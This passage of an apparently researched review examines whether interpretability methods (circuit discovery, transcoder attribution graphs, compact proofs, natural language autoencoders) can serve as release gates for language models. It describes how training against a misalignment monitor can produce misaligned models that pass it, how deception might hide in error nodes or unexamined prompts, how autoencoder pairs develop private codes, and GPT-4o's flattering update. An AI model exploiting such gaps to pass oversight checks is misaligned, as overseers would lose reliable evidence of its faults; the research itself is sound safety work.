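Lee and colleagues propose a standard that draws on both arguments. They argue that interpretability can serve as a form of evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong, a condition also on Moshkovitz and colleagues' checklist for explainability papers. It is reproducible if repeated analyses find the same mechanism, even when the data change somewhat. It is predictive if it states in advance what the model will do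 in specified new conditions.

Lee and colleagues' main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a gender, and chooses the masculine "El doctor". Suppose researchers find a neuron that causes this choice, and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession and is biased. Or it might respond to men, in which case its role is harmless. Both explanations are testable, and both pass every test on data like the training data. Their predictions differ only on new cases, such as a sentence about a man who is a baker, which should activate the neuron only if it responds to men. Lee and colleagues therefore treat being testable and passing tests as minimum conditions, and hold that correctly predicting new cases is what justifies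 acting on an explanation.

They judge four families of methods by these conditions, and none meets all three:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which reach their answers through concepts that experts have specified | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show which words a model weighted most | No | No | No |
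| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These are a position paper's judgements. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, directly measured the reproducibility of circuit discovery, a method that picks out the connections in a network that seem to produce a behaviour. Mahale imagines a company that has to describe its system's logic in a filing under the EU's AI Act, and asks whether two competent analysts would file the same description. The system studied was GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, and the behaviour was choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence.

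Mahale varied seven choices an analyst must make, using only options from published software. A fixed program turned each resulting circuit into a standard statement about which layers produce the behaviour and how many components take part. Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 yielded a statement, and two of these statements picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41%, was that early layers mainly produce the behaviour, followed at 28% by the statement that late layers mainly do.

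Standardising the metric for scoring circuits, the most influential choice, still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. When Mahale reduced the statements to the layers alone and compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs disagreed. At equal sizes, real circuits agreed more often than random ones, so they contain some information. The result covers one small model and one task, and the disagreement rate could be higher or lower in larger systems.

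Mahale suggests that a statement should be filed only if at least 1 − α of all defensible analyses support it. Even a lenient α of 0.2 would require 80%, about twice the share that the most common statement reached. A statement that passes could still be false, since all the analysts might share a mistake. But when the two most common statements contradict each other, a large share of the analyses must be wrong, and a committee that sees only one filing can't tell whether it comes from one of them.

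A team can narrow the dispute by using an explanation to make predictions about new conditions, testing them, and counting how many come true. The committee then has an error rate for the explanation itself, based on cases chosen to differ from the earlier tests. These cases are still a sample, but they give a better reason to extrapolate than a test score alone. Nanda has moved in a similar direction. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he said his team had given up complete understanding as a goal and now judges its methods by measured results on tasks that stand in for specific safety problems.

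### Potts's replies to the sceptics

Some sceptics doubt that interpretability will ever produce explanations worth testing in this way. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on language models, replies to several of them in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He rejects the objection that neural networks are too complex to explain, arguing that they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He thinks they should therefore be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still working to explain. He also lists ways the field has improved AI, in response to the complaint that it has not. His list starts in 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of analysing image classifiers to find a state-of-the-art one.

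Another objection is that engineers need results rather than understanding. Potts compares this view to structural engineers seeing no need for models of wind shear. The comparison fits the argument from untested conditions, because engineers have to approve a bridge before its worst storm. But engineers trust wind shear models because of their long record of correct predictions, which explanations of language models do not yet have.

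Potts largely agrees with the sceptics about safety. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced it by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. No one is publicly known to have used analysis of the model's internals to predict the problem or help fix it. That August, Potts wrote that he still had no success story to cite.

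He also considered how he would judge a model's risk if his livelihood depended on it. In the near term, he would rely on large, diverse teams trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and the settings become more adversarial. He therefore favours reliable tests for now, but shares the long-term concern that motivates the argument for causal accounts.

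### How a gate changes the models that reach it

A gate can change a tool's error rates, which both sides have so far treated as fixed. When a release depends on a tool's result, developers have a reason to keep revising a model until it passes. This selects for models that pass, whether or not they have the fault.

A forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), gives an example in which only 10% of a team's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the aims its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The team discards every model that fails and tries another idea. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

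Now suppose the team makes passing the test part of the training objective. According to the post, the chance probably stays near 10%, because training can turn a misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes. The 10% is a judgement that assumes such a change is easy to make, whereas the 50% follows from the arithmetic. The post compares this to finding a French speaker to give a prize to. Someone who stops strangers and asks each to translate a sentence will probably find one, but someone who advertises the sentence beforehand will get whoever looks it up first.

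Researchers have found in experiments that training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative. Measures of explanations have a similar weakness. Mahale cites work by Hsia and colleagues, who raised scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness without changing the predictions or the explanations.

Revising a model until it passes falls somewhere between discarding failures and training on the test. A commenter on the forum post objected that a team's ideas are unlikely to succeed or fail independently, since if alignment is hard, almost none of them will work. Each new attempt then mainly gives the test another chance to make a mistake. Take the 60% tool from the earlier example, and suppose that a fault survives every revision while the tool has a fresh, independent 40% chance of missing it each time. The probability that the faulty model passes at least once in five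 attempts is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

so the tool's effective sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 8%. If 10% of models start with such a fault, a pass within five attempts leaves a risk of about 9.3%, compared with 4.7% after a clean result on the first attempt. The committee needs to know how many attempts there were, because the final report looks the same in both cases.

Amodei recommends treating interpretability like a hidden test set, the data that machine learning researchers keep out of training to get an unbiased measure of performance. He says developers should be very hesitant to train on its outputs. They should also avoid consulting it too often during one production run, because each time they use the result to adjust training, a little information about the test leaks into the model. His own medical analogy, in which a doctor scans, treats and scans again, therefore fits only up to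 a point. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the forum post, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful held back for testing. A laboratory with several tools could train on some and keep at least one for the gate.

Using a tool once to raise a question creates little of this pressure. Suppose the tool leads auditors to a transcript in which the model misleads a user. The developers then work on that behaviour, and nothing rewards the model for passing the tool's check. But if they rerun the tool after each repair and stop when it no longer flags a problem, they are using it as a gate, and the pressure returns. They can avoid this by judging the repair with new behavioural tests.

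## Experiments with surrogate models

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on a surrogate for a language model. One describes the method, and the other uses it to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, arrived at its answers. The researchers measured how well the surrogate matched the original in several respects, and it matched much better in some than in others.

### Building a replacement model

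Each layer of a language model has two kinds of component. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's activation separately. Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention and replaced the MLPs. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the activation at one layer and help to predict the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer m is

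ŷ(m) = W(1,m)·a(1) + W(2,m)·a(2) + … + W(m,m)·a(m)

Here a(k) lists how strongly each feature at layer k is active, and W(k,m) holds what those features add at layer m. As with an SAE, training reduces the squared error and a penalty on active features, but the error is summed over all layers.

Researchers can also build a surrogate from SAEs by replacing each activation with the SAE's reconstruction of it. But this leaves the original MLP between one layer's features and the next layer's. The MLP is nonlinear, so it is hard to tell how much one feature contributes to another. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP.

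The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. When this transcoder replaced the MLPs, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The prompts were fairly demanding, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up, since each layer receives activations that earlier layers have distorted, and the transcoder was not trained on such activations. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features, but its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model's.

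A surrogate that picks a different word from the original model half the time is unreliable for explaining any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the surrogate for each prompt they study by adding back the transcoder's errors and fixing attention as it was in the original. This guarantees that the outputs match, so the match is not evidence that the features are the right ones.

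### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

An attribution graph shows how the corrected version gets from the prompt to the next token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the transcoder's errors and the possible outputs. A link from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the strength of s on this prompt and w(s→t) is how strongly s drives t. With attention fixed, the links into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 6 units from "Texas" features, 3 from "say a capital" features and 1 from errors. Researchers can then attribute 60% of its input to Texas.

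The researchers work backwards from the output and discard the nodes that have little influence on it. This usually cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links can remain, so they group features with similar roles by hand.

An error node holds the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. It has links to later nodes but none from earlier ones, so a path traced back to an error node stops there. In one example, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what caused the refusal. They point out that the transcoder was likely to do badly on such unusual text. Disguised requests are also among those a safety team most wants to understand.

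Some gaps don't show up as errors. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it chose "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how it identified 1945 as the correct year. That step depended on attention, which the method holds fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns as well. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although their inactivity can matter. For example, familiar names suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features, so explaining why it invents a fact may require knowing why those features were off.

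In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say their case studies are successes selected from that quarter, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Testing a graph on the original model

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a set of hypotheses to test on Haiku itself. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had one path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin" and another from "capital" through "say a capital". If the graph was right, suppressing the "Dallas" features would weaken "Texas" and leave "say a capital" unchanged. It did, and Haiku named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital"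 instead, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Swapping in California features from a prompt about Oakland changed the answer to "Sacramento". The researchers had settled the labels and groupings before running these tests, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

In another case, Haiku had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the second line had begun. The researchers had expected the model to improvise until the end of the second line and then pick a rhyme. Suppressing those features and adding one for "green" changed the final word when done at the line break but had no effect at any other token. The researchers found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

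In these tests, the researchers fix the MLP outputs over a range of layers while they change a feature, so direct effects within that range agree with the graph even if the original model uses a different mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in Haiku's output. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect. They also often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its normal strength before the output changed, although switching it off would have been the more natural test.

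They also tested the graphs on 20 prompts, where the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature. In another check, they disturbed the corrected replacement and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the two models had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew much larger over the following layers, so a graph is more reliable about the next step than about a long chain of steps.

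A correct link can still mislead if the features at its ends have the wrong labels. Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled features from text examples alone, even in simple addition, where they could check every case. For example, they labelled one feature as representing any sum that ends in 5, when it represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They expect labels for something as vague as refusal to be worse.

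Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote green-related words, but have different causal effects. Both are active when a user asks the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second leaves the answer unchanged. The second concerns colour codes, since suppressing it changes the answer to a question about the hex value of green.

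The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five lookalike features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked the language model Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, where a score of 0 meant always putting the right feature first and guessing would score 0.5 on average. With the usual descriptions, based on the text that activates a feature and the words it promotes, Opus scored 0.446, barely better than chance. Adding a list of the later features that each candidate drives improved the score to 0.355. The sample is small and the work is preliminary.

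### Agreement on familiar data

Simplified models had misled researchers before transcoders existed. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer language models on strings of nested brackets such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one still open. The researchers simplified the numbers that determine where the model attends, keeping only the directions in which these numbers varied most over 1,000 training strings.

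The simplified model, with only four dimensions left, made nearly all the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from it. Anyone who used the simplified model to forecast the original's behaviour would have predicted failures that did not occur.

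Another simplification had the opposite fault. Friedman and colleagues forced the model to attend only to its highest-scoring bracket. The simplified model matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. It would therefore have hidden some of the original's failures.

A repeat of the experiment used larger code-completion models trained on Java. Simplifying a single attention head that seems to copy words from earlier in the code reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in unfamiliar programming languages. Agreement fell less for spaces and common keywords, perhaps because predicting them depends more on the immediate context. Java code with deeper nesting showed no gap, so a change in the data does not always expose a difference.

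*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) offers a possible reason. In one small network, keeping two dimensions preserved an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until at least four were kept. A feature can account for little of the variation in a model's activations and still determine the model's output in difficult cases, and a simplification that keeps only what varies most will drop such a feature.

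Those surrogates went wrong by losing information, but a transcoder can also add a mechanism that the original lacks. In Olah's toy example, the original takes the absolute value of every number in a list. Two units per number do this exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A transcoder trained on random lists finds these units. Olah then made one particular list, with 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised this list and produced the whole answer at once, and its ordinary units for the first three numbers stopped responding to the list. The original had memorised nothing. The penalty on active features explains the difference, because the original's method needs three active features for that list and the memorised answer needs one.

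Olah could remove the memorised feature by also training the transcoder to match how the original's output changes when its input changes slightly. He doubts that an exact match would be desirable in real models, where each neuron serves several features. He presents the note as an early result.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related failure in the type of transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues used. The paper examines a small, hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network computes the XORs in one layer and combines them in the next. The transcoder gave the right output for all 16 possible inputs, but it went straight from the inputs to the final answer, with no feature for the second step. Once a feature is active, letting it write to later layers adds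 little to the training penalty, so training favours this shortcut. Comparing outputs on those 16 inputs could not have exposed the difference. Cutting the connection between the original network's layers did expose it, because the network then failed.

The evidence that this happens in real language models is preliminary. For some behaviours, cross-layer and single-layer transcoders lead to sharply different explanations. Ameisen and colleagues noticed a mild case themselves. When they used single-layer transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not show this.

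### What a lower reconstruction error shows

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs and compared designs by how much error they left for a given number of active features. Looking back in late 2025, the team could not say what its improvements on this measure meant. Zero error would have been excellent but was unrealistic, and it was unclear whether a lower but nonzero error was low enough, or what it implied about what the SAE could do. The team learned more from testing specific predictions. For example, it tested whether probes built on SAE features would hold up better on new data, and found that they mostly did not.

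Part of the difficulty is that the error is an average. Suppose one token in 1,000 comes from an unusual kind of text, and the surrogate completely fails to reconstruct the activations on those tokens. If those activations vary about as much as any others, the failure adds only 0.1 percentage points to the average error. A team that reduces the error from 11.5% to 11.4% may have fixed this failure or only improved slightly on ordinary text.

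Lower error doesn't necessarily make a surrogate more faithful to causes either. When Ameisen and colleagues enlarged the dictionary for their research model, its reconstructions improved. But when they perturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, replacements with larger dictionaries matched the original's response slightly less well.

Work from 2026 has mostly turned to other measurements. The Anthropic researchers who studied the lookalike features examined which ones change an answer, and the study of cross-layer transcoders compared them with a network whose workings were already known. Neither study gives a reconstruction error below which an explanation is safe to believe. A lower error shows at most that the surrogate accounts for more of the activations, averaged over the test data. This helps an investigator because fewer paths will end in error nodes.

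### Several explanations for one network

Even a perfect match between a surrogate and the model would not fully solve the problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough for them to list every possible explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then looked for explanations in the two ways researchers normally do.

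One way to explain a network is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that had perfect accuracy. They interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values were consistent with the neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

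The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for places in the network that could implement it. A mapping passes the causal test if changing a step of the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms, which compute XOR by different steps, and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

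As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 with the causal method. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. The number of explanations fell when one network had to learn several logic gates at once, which may be closer to the situation of a language model, which performs many tasks. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

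Language models are very different from these networks, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody can list all the explanations of a large model. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why it would. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't guarantee that it is true, because the true one may need one more neuron. Mahale's analysts disagreed about GPT-2 because they made different methodological choices, but in these experiments thousands of explanations score perfectly even under a single fixed standard.

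Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that this does not matter if an explanation predicts what the network will do and shows how to change it. That view is reasonable for an investigator, but less so for a committee that has to extrapolate to untested conditions.

### Explanations that yield a proof

The strictest standard in this literature requires an explanation to help prove something about the original model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general scheme, called compact proofs. A verifier program takes the model's weights and the explanation, and returns a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The program assumes the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't cover, so a mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

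In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the scheme to 151 very small transformers. Each had one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and had learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation was that the head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next one down, and copies the number it attends to most.

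A proof without any explanation has to run the model on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. The explanation makes shorter proofs possible. If order hardly matters and attention depends only on the size of the numbers, the verifier can check sequences with at most three distinct numbers and bound the rest from those. The more of the explanation a proof used, the less computation it needed, but the lower the accuracy it could guarantee:

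| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Separate the model's pathways and ignore order | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use the full account of attention and copying | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement in handling errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The models were equally accurate in every row. The gap between 99.92% and 70.2% comes from small irregularities in the weights that the explanation treats as noise. Gross and colleagues could not explain how these irregularities combine, so they had to assume the worst case in the proof. They found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, and that some of their shortest proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

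Proofs can also distinguish between rival explanations that both seem plausible. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied small networks trained on an abstract form of arithmetic. For one network, a proof based on the paper's own explanation guaranteed 100% accuracy, while a proof based on an earlier explanation could guarantee only 0%. The paper's method gave informative bounds on accuracy for a majority of the networks.

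The models studied so far have been small. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) lists their tasks as finding a maximum, modular addition (clock arithmetic) and more general group operations. It says the main obstacle to larger models is writing the proofs, which researchers have done by hand. It explores deriving them from a sparse dictionary instead. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also reports that proof-based and verification-based methods still work only on small models.

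Other researchers have made more progress by proving narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses an automated solver to check claims about a single circuit, such as that it makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program on every input in a stated range. The solver either confirms the claim or returns a counterexample. The paper explicitly does not claim to verify arbitrary language models from end to end. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that a mechanism found on one input also holds for nearby inputs. It includes results for one layer of GPT-2, but its multi-layer demonstration uses an artificial transformer with at most four layers, and the model in its practical example has only 1,218 parameters.

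Compact proofs are hard to extend to a model like Haiku because errors accumulate. The proof would have to cover the worst case for the 21.7% of MLP output that the transcoder misses, and for how those errors combine across layers. Errors that large would probably make the guarantee useless.

### Useful leads without an error rate

An investigator can use an attribution graph without settling most of these questions. Lindsey and colleagues changed the end of the couplet by altering features at the line break, which showed that those features affected Haiku's output on that prompt. This result would hold even if the rest of the graph were wrong. Rival explanations can also help, because an experiment is usually more informative when they imply different results.

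The experiments leave uncertain how often such leads are right. The figure of a quarter is the researchers' impression of how often a graph satisfied them, and a satisfying graph may be false. A better figure would be the share of all the graphs' predictions, counting failures, that hold on the original model. If a quarter of graphs did give a real insight, the discovery rule would favour making them whenever an insight was worth more than the time it takes to make four.

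A release committee needs the method's sensitivity and false positive rate. Measuring them requires a set of faulty and sound models and a rule for turning a graph into a verdict. None of these experiments has either, and nobody can convert their figures into a sensitivity. The 50% for the replacement model is a share of next tokens, and the 0.72 is a correlation between features. Friedman and colleagues measured how often two models agree, and Méloux and colleagues counted explanations.

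It is also unclear what would count as a clean graph. Even if a graph contains no path through a deception feature, the deception may be in an error node, in attention, or in a feature that matters because it is inactive. Each graph also covers only one prompt, which the researchers chose, and the deception may appear only on other prompts.

The proof by Gross and colleagues covers every input, but it guarantees only average accuracy. A proved accuracy of 95.31% allows the model to be wrong on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and someone could hide a deliberate fault in any of them. The proof also depends on a formal definition of the right answer, which is easy to give when the task is to find the largest of four numbers. Nobody has a definition of honesty, or of refusing to help with an attack, that a verifier could check.

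## Experiments with explanations written in plain language

Attribution graphs take trained researchers a long time to interpret. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces explanations in ordinary English, which anyone can read but may believe too readily. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models and released others for open models, so outside researchers could also test how much of each explanation is true.

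### How an NLA learns to write descriptions

In an NLA, one adapted copy of the model under study, the verbalizer V, turns an activation h into a description z, and another, the reconstructor R, tries to rebuild h from z. Researchers choose one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scale each activation from that layer to length 1. V writes four or five short passages, and R keeps only the layers up to the chosen one. Training reduces the average squared error:

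L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

The two copies learn in different ways. R receives a text and a target vector, so each training step can move its output closer to the target. V produces words, which training cannot adjust by small amounts, so V writes several descriptions of the same activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the ones from which R rebuilt h most accurately.

Exact copies of the model write nonsense at first, because they have never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Training both copies on these guesses brought the fraction of variance explained (FVE) to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8. In some early runs without Claude's guesses, the descriptions turned into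 garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

L rewards only closeness to h, not truth. Claude's guesses don't provide the truth about the model either, because Claude saw only the text, not the activations.

### Accurate reconstruction with false claims

The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model, has an FVE of about 0.61. To measure its accuracy, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran it on ordinary text and had another language model check each claim against that text. About 64% of its claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, it identified the subject correctly but cited a chronicle that does not appear in the passage.

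The NLAs for open models have a similar weakness. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four that Anthropic released. One automated judge saw only the description and had to answer questions about the original text, then pick its true continuation from ten candidates. Another judge compared the description's claims with the text.

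| Model under study | Questions answered correctly | True continuation picked | Claims the text contradicts or does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

Many of the unsupported claims were false, though a claim can also be unsupported because the text leaves the matter open. One text stated that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. A reader could tell from the description that the sentence gave someone's actual name, but the names it supplied, "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", were all wrong.

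Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, the descriptions became more informative, but an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose along with the FVE. The correlation between the index and the FVE was 0.78 for one model and at least 0.90 for the other two.

Lek and colleagues also cite an experiment on how far the starting guesses determine the result. In the summer of 2026, researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. One started from normal guesses by Claude, and the other from statements that Claude had been told to make related to the text but false. The normal NLA finished with an FVE of 0.70 and the other with 0.68, but only 0.7% of the second NLA's claims about the text were correct, up from 0.08% before reinforcement learning. In the normal NLA, reinforcement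 learning lowered the share of correct claims from 21% to 7.6%.

This may be partly because Claude kept quoting the last words of each text correctly, even when instructed to write only falsehoods. Those words matter a great deal for reconstruction. An NLA trained on just the part of each guess about the last words reached 0.67. False claims can also carry information if they vary with the text in a regular way. If texts about exercise machines always led to a false claim about exercise books, the reconstructor could learn the connection.

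Training did remove wording that carried no information. In another run, the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to each of Claude's guesses, and the sentence disappeared from the NLA's output within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning.

These results come from one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration for that model. The NLA for Opus 4.6 makes far more correct claims, yet its FVE is lower than that of either Qwen NLA. A higher FVE therefore does not show which of two NLAs for different models is more truthful.

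Changing the reward helps somewhat. Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor receives the activation with random noise added and uses the description to remove the noise. Unlike the usual reward, the new reward can reflect that a description rules out some possible activations even if it leaves their average unchanged. On the three models, this reduced the share of unsupported claims from 78–84% to 61–73%, with a similar gain in usefulness, though most claims were still unsupported.

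### Why the score misses false details

True wording would have an advantage if it usually brought the reconstruction closer to the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this effect by deleting claims one at a time from the descriptions for Opus 4.6. Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy.

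Šekrst and Geld reply that this order is expected if the reconstructor responds to how close an explanation's subject is to the right one. An explanation that names the wrong Korean king still places the activation among those for Korean history, so the mistake earns credit. They add that if the score penalised claims for being false, further training should have reduced the number of false claims, but it did not.

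*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests the distinction on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Each comparison used the NLA's reconstructor to turn two candidate descriptions into vectors, then selected the description whose vector was closer to the real activation. This method selected descriptions of the right activation over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Another language model then altered a single claim in each description, a change about as small as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The method selected the original over the altered version only 60.2% of the time. With a standard error of 6.7 points, this is not clearly better than guessing.

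The second result should be interpreted cautiously because the experiment assumed that the NLA's original descriptions were true. Lek and colleagues found many unsupported claims for the same model, so some of the comparisons were probably between two false claims, and even a good judge could score near 50% on those. However, the judge could check the claims against the activation itself, which a human reader cannot do.

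*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen NLA by replacing each with a false alternative. The replacement detectably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of the claims. This is a lower bound, because in a control the method succeeded only 28% of the time in recovering a topic that the activation did encode. The paper also found that probes were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject, which suggests that the activations often lack the details. But the verbalizer is a full language model, so it can write a likely detail whether or not the activation contains one.

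Dingeto found a different failure after training NLAs on artificial texts whose content could be computed exactly. The verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording served as a signal that the reconstructor had learned to use. An independent reconstructor could make little use of that wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes in the Claude NLAs by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so hidden codes probably do not account for most of the false claims in those descriptions.

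### An English prompt answered in Russian

An explanation with false details can still give investigators a useful lead. Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this with an NLA during the pre-release audit. In one transcript, a user writing in English mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

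The researchers then counted references to languages in five transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the reply long before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a non-native speaker whose first language was "really" Russian.

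The prompts contained little to justify such a persistent idea, so the researchers suspected the training data. They thought some examples might pair an English translation of a foreign-language prompt with a response mistakenly left in the original language. A model trained on these examples would learn to look for hints of a user's "real" language and reply in it. They later found training data like this.

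NLA descriptions regularly include invented quotations and other false details, but this lead came from a theme that recurred at many tokens and did not depend on those details. If the verbalizer had been naming languages without basis, its descriptions of each transcript would probably have included several languages instead of mainly one. The researchers confirmed the lead with training examples they could read without the NLA. The search would have made sense even if the statement about the user was wrong. For example, the activations might have encoded a plan to answer in Russian, with no belief about the user's first language.

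Finding the malformed data confirmed the lead but did not show how much of the language switching the data caused. It is also uncertain how much the NLA added. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, described the behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for their top five hypotheses. One model included the malformed data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six. Three other causes, also taken from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies, each appeared in the first three guesses at least 80% of the time.

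Plausible hypotheses are easy to list, so an NLA has to do more than add another one. In the Russian case, its descriptions showed the language appearing early and persistently, which gave the researchers a reason to favour one hypothesis. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools can usefully generate hypotheses in other settings, such as scanning large numbers of transcripts. But when explaining a particular behaviour, they think it is harder to tell which hypothesis is correct.

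### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

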